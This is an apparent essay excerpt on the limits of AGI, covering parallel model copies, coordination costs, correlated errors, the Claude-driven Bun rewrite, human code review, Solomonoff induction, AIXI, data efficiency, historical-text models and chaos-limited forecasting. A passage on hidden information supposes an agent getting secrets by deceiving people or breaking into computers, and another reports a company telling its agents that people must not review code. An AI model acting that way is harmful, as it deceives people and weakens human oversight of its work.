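Going from 100 copies to 1,000 saves 51 minutes and adds 4,500 copy-hours, nearly all of them idle. An operator can avoid most of this waste by pausing copies during the sequential part and using the chips for something else. Making each copy twice as fast would save far more time than adding copies, because it would also halve the time for the sequential part. On inherently sequential problems, where *s* is close to 1, extra copies add almost nothing.

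Amdahl's law assumes a task of fixed size. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. Suppose the sequential part still takes 5 hours, but 1,000 copies then spend 95 hours each on the part that can be divided. They finish in 100 hours what would take one copy 95,005 hours, a speedup of about 950 times. Open-ended work, such as searching a large body of software for security flaws, can grow this way, but a task with a fixed end, such as proving one particular theorem, often can't.

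Whether an operator can afford to save time by running extra copies depends on how much each copy costs. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete half the time. This measure has grown rapidly, but in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that it leaves out what the work costs. He found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the most capable systems was rising exponentially. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, instead found that the cost of AI relative to human labour had not risen across successive leading models, measured at the task length each could complete half the time. Even when its analysis capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, that task length still doubled about every three months. If Redwood is right, an operator could run many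 redundant copies to save time and still spend less than on a human expert.

### The costs of communication

Copies that work on the same task usually have to communicate. *SquidAgent* (2026) describes the time a group needs as the time of its slowest member plus the overhead of working in parallel, and recommends dividing a stage of work only if this total is less than the time needed to do the parts one after another. The comparison is hard to make in advance because language models estimate their own running time poorly and tend to give the time a human engineer would need.

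Even a little coordination time per copy can cancel the benefit of using many copies. Suppose a task takes one copy 100 hours, and 5 of those hours can't be divided among copies. Suppose also that each copy adds 36 seconds of coordination, during which no other work can happen. With 100 copies, the task takes just under 7 hours. With 1,000, coordination alone takes 10 hours and the whole task takes about 15. The task finishes fastest with about 97 copies. Dividing the copies into teams with coordinators can slow the growth in coordination time, as it does in companies.

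Experiments with small groups show similar overhead. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested groups of AI agents on building applications. These agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. Token use per agent was lowest in groups of around eight and rose in larger groups. Token use measures computation rather than time, so a larger group might still have finished sooner.

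*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to the performance of one, two, four and eight agents on AI research tasks lasting up to 72 hours. The formula has diminishing returns built in, so the fit is not independent evidence for them. It also assumes that enough agents can bring performance close to the maximum in any fixed time. Amdahl's law makes this implausible for tasks with a long sequential part, and eight agents are too few to test that assumption.

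### Errors that copies share

Several copies can check one another's answers, but this helps less when they make the same mistakes. If three copies each get 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong, a majority vote is wrong 2.8 percent of the time when their errors are independent and 10 percent of the time when they always make the same errors.

Most cases fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the errors of any two copies when they estimate a quantity. Averaging the estimates of *N* copies then reduces random error as much as averaging

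1 / (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*)

independent estimates. This is Amdahl's formula with *ρ* in place of *s*. At a correlation of 0.05, 1,000 copies are worth 19.6 independent judges, and at 0.5, no number of copies is worth more than two. Identical copies are likely to share any mistake that comes from their training, and a misleading document that fools one will probably fool the others. Different instructions, different information or a second model can make their errors less alike.

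### Which tasks gain from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. They tested four kinds of team:

- **Independent.** The agents work separately, and the system joins their results without comparing them.
- **Centralised.** A coordinator assigns the work and checks the results.
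- **Decentralised.** The agents debate with one another until they agree.
- **Hybrid.** A coordinator directs the agents, who can also exchange some messages directly.

The table gives the change in average success compared with a single agent.

| Tasks | Change with a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
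| Operating a computer by text commands | +2% (independent), −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software faults | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

On financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 35 percent of the time and a centralised team 63 percent. The single agent had to search sources one at a time and ran out of steps before it had covered enough, while a team could search several at once. In Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 57 percent of the time and independent teams 17 percent. A single agent could make an object by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. Teams split this short sequence among several agents, one of which might check an inventory that all of them could already see, and used much of their budget on messages.

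Coordination overhead ranged from 58 percent of a single agent's work for independent teams to 515 percent for hybrid teams. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. From the agents' logs, Kim and colleagues estimated that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work. The effect on results was much smaller, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

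These results understate what copying could add. Kim and colleagues gave every system the same total budget, so each agent in a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. This fairly tests whether dividing the work is efficient, but an operator with spare chips can give every copy a full budget. The study also measured success rather than elapsed time. Two task sets had only 20 problems each, and the statistical model explained 37 percent of the variation in performance. Still, it picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of the configurations held back to test it, so the kind of task seems to be a useful guide to whether a team will help.

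### Porting Bun in eleven days

Genewein and colleagues illustrate AI's working speed with a project that used dozens of copies at once. The project rewrote Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. He ran about 50 workflows over 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner, who works for Bun's owner, Anthropic, estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year, which would make the AI port about 33 times as fast.

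Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tested the process on three of the 1,448 files. Two minutes into the first full run, the agents began to interfere with one another. One used a command that set aside unfinished changes, another restored them, and a third discarded changes. Sumner banned the commands. The disk was too small to give each agent its own copy of the project, so he divided the agents among four copies, 16 to each. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

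For each agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for mistakes. These reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious errors that the compiler had missed. Withholding the reasoning made them less likely to repeat the writer's mistakes, but all the agents still shared the same weights.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents rewriting Bun in Rust wrote the code in about two days, but none of it worked at first. Most of the remaining time went to fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and getting the program to pass its tests. If the agents had written the code instantly, the project would still have taken about nine days. Shared hardware also caused delays, because one slow search could freeze the disk for minutes.

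The port was unusually well suited to many copies working in parallel. The agents had a working program to translate, could divide it file by file, and could check the result against tests with about a million individual checks. Sumner still monitored the workflows on most days and changed their instructions when they went wrong. The result was good enough for everyday use in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The programmer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the copy installed on his own computer.

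### Human review as a bottleneck

Most software projects do not have such thorough tests, so people have to check more of the work. In many companies, a colleague reviews each programmer's changes before they go into the main program. If an AI needs four hours to write a change and a person needs one hour to review it, writing it instantly would make the whole process only five times faster.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much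 to check.

The company relied more on AI review instead of waiting for its human reviewers to catch up. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviews also became less thorough, and the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. After the first human review, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer than comparable ones to be merged into the main program.

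He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality, as measured by the share of changes developers had to undo. But this measure misses many defects and long-term maintenance problems. The study covers one company with unusually favourable conditions, and developers chose when to adopt AI. With stricter controls, the estimated gain was about 1.5-fold.

Human review is therefore a bottleneck that a company can remove if it accepts the risk. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between people who see human review as an obstacle to AI's productivity gains and people who think humans must stay involved and accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM takes the first view and tells its agents that people must not review code. Removing human review saves time, but it also removes the check most likely to catch any mistakes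 that other copies of the same model miss.

### What copying adds to one copy

Running many copies of a model makes up for some of its limits better than others. If an archive is too large for one context window, an operator can divide it among many copies. This works well when each part makes sense on its own, but a copy that reads only one part may miss how it relates to the rest. Running more copies does not shorten a long chain of dependent steps, and copies with the same training share many gaps in their knowledge.

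The shared-limits argument is therefore wrong to compare an AGI only with a single person. An organisation is a better comparison because it also divides work, spends effort on coordination and is subject to Amdahl's law. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau near the human level, at least when many systems work together. But organisations already achieve far more than any individual, so matching one would not by itself put an AGI beyond what people can do together.

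The operator's main advantage over a human organisation is that it can expand quickly and cheaply. A company that needs 10,000 more engineers has to find, hire and train them, which can take years. An operator with enough free chips could start 10,000 copies of a capable model within minutes, give them all the same background knowledge, and stop them when the work is done.

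## Learning and deciding with incomplete information

Starting more copies of a model does not supply a fact that none of them has. *Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017), a paper that compares human and machine intelligence, discusses an intellect that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which could calculate the entire future of the universe. It would need a correct model of how the world works, complete data about the present, and enough computing power to combine the two. Laplace knew that nobody would ever have all three, and recommended using probability to handle what is missing.

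A more intelligent machine may find a better model, and a faster one can do more of the calculation. How much either can learn from the data depends on whether the information it needs is missing or only hard to extract.

### Two kinds of cipher

In a one-time pad, the key is a random string of letters as long as the message. Sender and receiver number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25. The sender adds each key letter to the matching message letter, subtracting 26 from any total above 25, and the receiver reverses the process. With the key QLV, the message CAT becomes SLO:

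| | First letter | Second letter | Third letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | C = 2 | A = 0 | T = 19 |
| Key | Q = 16 | L = 11 | V = 21 |
| Sum | S = 18 | L = 11 | O = 40 − 26 = 14 |

An eavesdropper who intercepts SLO can find a key that turns it back into CAT. But the key PXI turns it into DOG, and UHW turns it into YES. There are 26³ = 17,576 possible three-letter messages, and for each of them exactly one key produces SLO. Since all keys are equally likely, the intercepted letters give the eavesdropper no reason to prefer one message to another:

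P(message | SLO) = P(message)

In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the general proof that no eavesdropper, however intelligent, can work out a message encrypted with a one-time pad from the intercepted letters alone. The eavesdropper can still guess from context and see how long the message is. The proof assumes that the key is random, secret and never reused. In the 1940s Soviet officials reused parts of their pads, and American codebreakers read some of the messages.

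Ordinary ciphers work differently. AES, which is widely used, can encrypt a message of any length with a 128-bit key. Almost all of the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys would decrypt an intercepted English paragraph into gibberish, so the intercepted text contains enough information to identify the right one. Only the amount of computation needed to find that key protects the message. An attacker who tested a billion billion keys per second would need up to 11 trillion years, though nobody has proved that there is no faster method.

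People often cannot tell which of these situations they are in. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with high accuracy. Eye doctors had looked at such photographs for decades without knowing that they contained this information.

### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff gave a mathematical account of how much an ideal learner could extract from its data. His method, Solomonoff induction, gives every program *L* bits long a starting weight of 2^−*L*, so each extra bit halves the weight. The learner discards every program that contradicts the data so far and predicts the outcome with the greatest total weight among the remaining programs.

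The length in bits of the shortest program that produces a sequence is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, *K*. If the sequence consists of 0s and 1s and involves no chance, a short argument limits the number of wrong predictions:

1. The total weight of all programs is at most 1 at the start.
2. The shortest correct program starts with weight 2^−*K*. The learner never discards it, because it never contradicts the data.
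3. When the learner predicts the wrong bit, at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that did not predict the right one. The learner discards all of these.
4. After *m* mistakes, the remaining weight is therefore at most 2^−*m*. It is also at least 2^−*K*, so *m* cannot exceed *K*.

If 1,000 bits are enough to describe the rule behind a sequence, the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence goes on for ever. A similar bound holds when the world involves chance. Let *p*_*t* be the true probability that bit number *t* is a 1, given the bits before it, and *q*_*t* the learner's estimate. Then the expected total of the squared errors satisfies

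E[(*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)² + …] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × *K*

where *K* is now the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. The learner still cannot predict a coin toss, but it soon learns whether the coin is biased.

Even this learner needs observations. If the rule contains 1,000 random bits that the learner has not yet seen, it will get about 500 of them wrong, as would any other learner. But the bound suggests that a learner could manage with much less data than people use. The basic equations of known physics fit on a page or two, perhaps 50,000 bits of text, while a cheap camera records millions of bits every second. A full description of what the camera sees would be far longer than the equations, because it would have to include how matter is arranged as well as its laws.

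### AIXI and the cost of perfect learning

Solomonoff's learner only predicts. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, also acts. It gives every computable environment a weight in the same way, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Shane Legg and Hutter later turned this into a measure of intelligence. An agent *π* scores

the sum over all environments *μ* of 2^−*K*(*μ*) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

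where *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment *μ*. No agent scores higher than AIXI. As Genewein and colleagues point out, this does not mean that AIXI does best in every environment, since an agent built for one environment can beat it there.

No computer can run either method exactly. Deciding whether a program fits the data requires determining whether it will ever produce its next bit, and Turing's proof rules out a general method for doing so. Approximations improve with more computation, but even the simplest ones need impossible amounts. There are about 2 × 10^90 programs of 300 bits. A computer at Lloyd's physical limit for one kilogram of matter would need about 10^32 years to spend a single operation on each.

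Practical learners have to search far more selectively, using assumptions about which explanations are likely. Genewein and colleagues describe language model training as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's method, because a model has to find regularities in a vast range of text to predict it well. No one knows how close such training can come to the ideal.

### "That Alien Message"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the best-known argument that a superintelligence might need very little data. In his story "That Alien Message" (2008), a civilisation of brilliant people discovers that beings outside its universe are sending it a few images of their own world. In the long gaps between images, the people work out the physics of the outside world, and they eventually outwit the beings who live there. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam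 would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though he does not claim that it would prefer that theory to Newton's.

The number of bits in images of a falling apple does not rule out deducing general relativity from them. A frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits before compression, many times more than a statement of the theory. The blogger titotal replied in *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* (2023) that much simpler explanations would fit the same images.

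Three frames of the falling apple give three positions, and therefore two speeds and one acceleration. Any theory in which the apple accelerates downwards at that rate fits equally well. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity's prediction differs from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, or a few millionths of a millimetre over a fall of five metres. A pixel covers a much larger distance, so the frames contain no usable evidence for Einstein over Newton, just as a text encrypted with a one-time pad contains no evidence for one message over another of the same length.

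Yudkowsky's claim holds in a weaker form, since he wrote only that general relativity would be one hypothesis among others. But a theory that takes 100 more bits to state than a simpler one starts with 2^100 times less weight, and there may be an enormous number of other theories of the same length. A machine with finite hardware could not examine them all. It would need some reason to single out the right one, and could not safely act on that theory until it had.

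The story is more convincing as a point about human history. Physicists had far more data than they needed for many of their discoveries, and often took decades to see what it implied. Those discoveries could therefore have been made with less data, but neither Yudkowsky's argument nor Solomonoff's bound establishes how much less a real machine could use.

### How much text people and models learn from

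Current models need much more data than people do to learn language. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears no more than about 100 million words by age 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the estimate for a child.

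This overstates the difference in learning ability, because Qwen3 also learned more than 100 languages and a great deal of law, chemistry and programming. Children also have other sources of information. Griffiths suggests thinking of evolution as training on a larger dataset, which leaves each child with useful biases. The human genome can store less than a gigabyte, so evolution cannot have passed on much detailed knowledge through it, but a good learning method might not take up much space.

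Children also see and touch things. The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second, by Zheng and Meister's estimate. At that rate, a child who has been awake for 16,000 hours by age four has received about 7 petabytes, some 50 times as much as all of Qwen3's training text. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument. But most of this input is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to speak well, so vision cannot explain most of the difference.

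Recent research suggests that developers can reduce the data a model needs by using more computation. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues asked how well a model could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. Training for longer on the same text eventually made models worse, because they began to memorise it. The researchers countered this by penalising large weights much more strongly and by combining the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that the best combination of these techniques could match their standard method with about a fifth of the data.

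Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau went further on a narrow task, Sudoku, in *Less is More* (2025). Her network had only about 5 million weights and revised its answer repeatedly. After training on 1,000 very hard puzzles and rearranged versions of them, it solved 87 percent of the new puzzles in her test. Sudoku has a few exact rules, so this result may not carry over to language.

Developers have a practical reason to continue this work, since they will run out of new high-quality text later this decade, according to an estimate cited by Genewein and colleagues. Programs can generate more data by playing games, solving problems with checkable answers or acting in simulations. That works well when a computer can check the results, but a simulation cannot supply facts that its makers never put into it.

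### Bandwidth and the embodiment factor

People also take information in far more slowly than language models do. Lawrence thinks that this apparent weakness helps to explain human intelligence. He defines an agent's embodiment factor as

computing power / communication bandwidth

and gives these rough figures:

| | Computer | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 10 billion FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second, with a question mark |
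| Communication | 1 billion bits per second | 100 bits per second |
| Embodiment factor | About 10 | About 10^16 |

A person can therefore share only a tiny fraction of what their brain computes. Lawrence compares the human mind to a Formula 1 engine in a car with bicycle tyres, whose driver needs extraordinary control to use any of the power. People cannot read a shared model of the world directly, so each has to build their own, including models of other people. These models let people convey a great deal with few words or none. In one of Lawrence's examples, a man who knows that his partner's mother is seriously ill comes home to find his partner sitting in silence. He makes her favourite hot drink, and she understands from this that he has realised her mother has died.

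The figures have changed since 2017, but the gap remains. Dividing the full range of estimates for the brain's computation by the estimated 10 bits per second gives a human factor between 10^14 and 10^20. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and typically has a network link of 400 billion bits per second, so its factor is about 2,500.

Lawrence infers that machines with so much bandwidth may not need abstractions like those people use. Li gives a reason to doubt this. An agent learns from experience by recognising that a situation has come up before, but raw observations almost never repeat exactly. If an agent makes *T* observations, each equally likely to be any of *X* possibilities, the chance that any two are identical is about

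1 − exp(−*T*² / 2*X*)

A picture made of only 100 black or white dots has 2^100 possible versions. If a billion such pictures are drawn at random, the chance that any two match is less than one in a trillion. Real images are not equally likely, so repeats are more common than in this calculation, but any learner with finite memory still has to group similar observations and ignore many of their differences.

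Language models also have a bottleneck. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text, but its weights take up only 70 gigabytes at one byte each, so the model cannot store most of that text word for word. A narrow channel to other minds may therefore be one way to encourage abstraction, but it is not the only way.

### The abstraction barrier

It is harder to say whether models can form abstractions that their training texts do not already contain. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible obstacle called the abstraction barrier, which one of them, Alexander Lerchner, hypothesized. Over thousands of years, people turned raw experience into concepts such as force and cause. Language models learned these concepts from human writing and may only be able to recombine them. Lerchner argues that computation cannot discover basic new concepts without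 an agent whose experience connects symbols to physical reality.

To illustrate this, Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with the scientific knowledge in that text limited to what was known before Newton. They think it is very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* quotes a similar example from the writer Adam Mastroianni, in which an AI that had learned everything the ancient Greeks knew is asked how to land on the moon and replies that the moon is a god.

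The texts from before Newton in the thought experiment lack both modern concepts and most of the observations that led physicists to relativity and quantum theory. No person in 1650 could have worked out either theory from a library, so a model's failure to do so would not reveal a weakness specific to machines.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a fairer test, which is to train a model on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it can discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. By 1911 physicists had special relativity and the mathematics of curved spaces, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. Most of the information was available, and the main remaining task was to find the right idea.

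Tom Zahavy, also of Google DeepMind, expects language models to fail such a test. In *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), he distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, and induction derives a rule from many cases. Abduction proposes a new explanation, and Zahavy argues that Einstein needed it because he had too few observations for induction. He thinks a language model could deduce the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but not arrive at the assumptions themselves. As a remedy, he proposes a model that can simulate the physical world consistently and draw on more than text. Even if he is right, his argument does not establish a limit on AGI in general, because the remedy is a change of design.

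### Experiments with models trained on old texts

Several groups have built models like the one in the thought experiment. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained one mainly on texts from before 1900 and described to it the results that led to modern physics. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily that draws on a Nature report, one of the model's outputs suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But the model did not develop the idea, and it usually failed.

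Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They tested it on computer programming, which its texts could not have contained. They showed the model a few example programs in Python, then gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved a few, all with single-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

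These failures are weak evidence for an abstraction barrier, because the models also do poorly on much easier tasks. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared several of them with their own TypewriterLM on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Model | Latest intended texts | Weights | Score on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
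| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% |
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

A model that gets most school science questions wrong was unlikely to discover relativity. Some of the questions would also have puzzled a well-educated person in 1913. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap between talkie and an otherwise identical model trained on modern text shrank by about half. Bad scans of old books also hurt performance. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent.

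A success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge gets into the training texts through misdated documents and through introductions and footnotes added later. Talkie, for example, can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936. According to the description of *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a stricter version of Hla's model, the standard version was trained on some texts from after 1900.

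Researchers cannot avoid the problem by instructing a modern model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier, because *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this does not reliably remove what the model learned later. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test that shows how much this matters. Researchers gave a model with 20 billion weights pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's accounts of motion near the speed of light, and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. The model chose correctly 87 percent of the time when the descriptions used the real names, but did no better than chance when neutral labels replaced them, except on relativity, where the formula revealed the answer. The test covered only five episodes and one fairly small model, so it is more a warning about testing methods than a measure of what AI can do.

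An experiment with artificial data avoids the problem of leaks. As 张 recounts, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law of gravitation. The model learned something about the orbits, but when the researchers looked for the law behind its predictions, they found a different wrong law for each planetary system. The data contained the information, but the model failed to extract it.

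Other designs can succeed where that model failed. In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of real motions of the Sun, planets and moons, then used a program that searches for simple formulas to describe what the network had learned. It recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But the researchers had built in some of Newton's laws of motion and chosen what kind of formula to look for, so the program found the law using human concepts rather than inventing its own.

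Mathematics offers some evidence against a strict barrier. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Mullainathan regards the result as real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions, though it also combined ideas already in the literature. Genewein and colleagues themselves treat the barrier as an open question.

### Private and unrecorded facts

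People keep some facts secret, which limits how well anyone else can decide. Suppose an investment gains $100 if a competitor's secret product fails and loses $50 if it succeeds, and each outcome is equally likely. Investing earns $25 on average. An investor who knew the outcome in advance would invest only when it was profitable, and would earn $50 on average. If the available evidence doesn't change the odds, no investor, however intelligent, can earn the other $25 without finding out more about the product.

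An agent can be much better than its rivals while facing the same uncertainty. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported that their program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals at six-player poker, although it could not see their cards. It won an average of about five big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the game). That is a strong result in professional poker, but luck would still decide most individual hands. Hidden information reduced the value of better play but did not eliminate it. An agent can also get hidden information the way people do, by asking, paying, deceiving or breaking into computers.

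Nobody recorded most facts about the past, and many records have disappeared. Sophocles wrote more than 120 plays, of which seven survive complete. If no copy or quotation of a lost play remains, an AGI could write a convincing imitation but could not know what the original said. Software can sometimes recover text from a damaged record, if the information survives. In 2023 and 2024 a team of students used machine learning to read parts of a scroll that the eruption of Vesuvius had carbonised in AD 79 and that was too fragile to unroll. They worked from scans of the scroll, which contained the text but not in a form people could see unaided.

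The economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out in 1945 that much economically important knowledge is scattered among individuals. A worker might know that a machine is idle or a supplier is unreliable, for example, and may never write it down. A program working in many companies at once could collect more of this knowledge than any person, but it would still depend on people being willing to share it, or on sensors and records that captured it.

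### Facts that require action

Some questions remain open however much an agent observes. Suppose half of all patients choose to take a drug, and 80 percent of them recover, compared with 40 percent of the others. The drug may double everyone's chance of recovery, or it may do nothing and the patients who take it may be those with milder illness. If no record shows how ill each patient was, both explanations fit the data, and observing a million more patients would not show which is correct.

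A trial that assigns the drug at random can show whether it works. If it does, the recovery rates will again be 80 percent with the drug and 40 percent without it. If it does nothing, about 60 percent of each group will recover, because both groups will contain the same mixture of mild and severe cases. An AGI would need such a trial as much as a person would, unless other evidence about the drug's effects could replace it. An AGI running the trial would also have to wait while the patients recovered.

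An agent therefore has to decide how much effort to spend on gathering information. Griffiths notes that information is worth more to someone who will have more chances to use it, which is one reason for people to explore when young and rely on what they know when old. A program whose copies can share a discovery has many more chances to use it than one person. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI needs no separate curiosity drive, because it explores whenever it expects what it learns to bring enough reward later.

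Exploration has risks that passive learning does not. Solomonoff's learner can make many mistakes and continue, because a wrong prediction does not change what happens next. But one wrong action can destroy a laboratory or start a war. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that AIXI can also fail by being too cautious. If its starting assumptions make every unfamiliar action look disastrous, it may never try one and never discover that the assumptions were wrong.

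## Systems that cannot be predicted for long

More precise data improves a forecast only while the remaining errors stay small. In a chaotic system such as the weather, these errors grow exponentially, so prediction fails after a limited time even if the forecaster knows the system's laws exactly. This limit applies to programs as well as people. How far ahead either can predict depends on how fast errors grow, how precisely the forecaster can measure the present, and how much error the task tolerates.

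### The forecast formula

Suppose errors grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) in each time *τ*, known as the Lyapunov time. An initial error *δ*₀ becomes *δ*₀*e*^(*t*/*τ*) after time *t*. If the task can tolerate an error of size Δ, the forecast is useful for

*T* = *τ* ln(Δ/*δ*₀)

Because of the logarithm, much more accurate measurements extend a prediction only a little. If errors double every two days, *τ* is 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 days. Measurements 1,000 times more accurate then add 2.9 × ln 1,000, or about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds another 20.

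| Improvement in measurement | Days gained if errors double every two days | Days gained if errors double every five days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 | 17 |
| 1,000 times | 20 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 times | 40 | 100 |

The five-day figure comes from early computer simulations of the atmosphere. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) notes that this figure describes large-scale weather and is only an upper limit on the doubling time, because errors start in small structures and spread to larger ones. The formula also assumes a constant growth rate. As *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017) explains, mathematicians define that rate for infinitely small errors over infinitely long times, but real forecasts have finite errors and cover finite times.

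### Lorenz's finite horizon

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better measurements might help even less than the formula suggests. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains why. Errors in the position and strength of a large low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside them double faster still. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models, and treats the air in each box as uniform.

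Suppose a model gives useful forecasts for seven days and its operators halve the width of the boxes. If errors in the newly visible structures grow twice as fast, the finer model gains only 3.5 days. The next halving gains 1.75 days, and the total approaches a fixed limit:

7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days

An infinitely powerful computer would therefore only double the range of the original forecast.

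*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) proposes that a limit of this kind exists whenever the growth rate rises fast enough as errors get smaller. For example, suppose an error of size *δ* grows at the rate *aδ*^(−*σ*), where *a* and *σ* are positive constants. Then d*δ*/d*t* = *aδ*^(1−*σ*), and the time until the error reaches Δ is

*T* = (Δ^*σ* − *δ*₀^*σ*) / (*aσ*)

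The prediction time can never exceed Δ^*σ*/(*aσ*), however small the initial error. The paper cites estimates of 7 to 15 days for the atmosphere. Palmer notes that nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion behave this way.

Simulations support Lorenz. In *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather*, Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022) reduced the uncertainty about the starting conditions of 12 real weather situations in steps, down to a thousandth of its present level. This extended forecasts by only four to five days, compared with 20 in the example above. Nearly all of the gain came from the first tenfold reduction. After that, rapidly growing errors from heat released in clouds limited further improvement. The result depends on how well their model represents the real atmosphere.

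Forecasters have not yet reached that point. Selz and colleagues found that this fast growth of errors from small scales matters little on average at current levels of uncertainty. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that errors in large-scale patterns may often set the limit on regional forecasts. Better measurement of large weather systems could therefore still extend forecasts by several days, but by much less after that.

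### How atomic uncertainty becomes visible

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), an AI Impacts essay by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, applies chaos theory to a superintelligence that has unlimited computing power but must obey the laws of physics. Its instruments have finite precision, and heat and quantum effects add uncertainty that no instrument can remove. Chaos amplifies this uncertainty until it affects events that people care about. An agent cannot plan around the details of events it cannot predict, so extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

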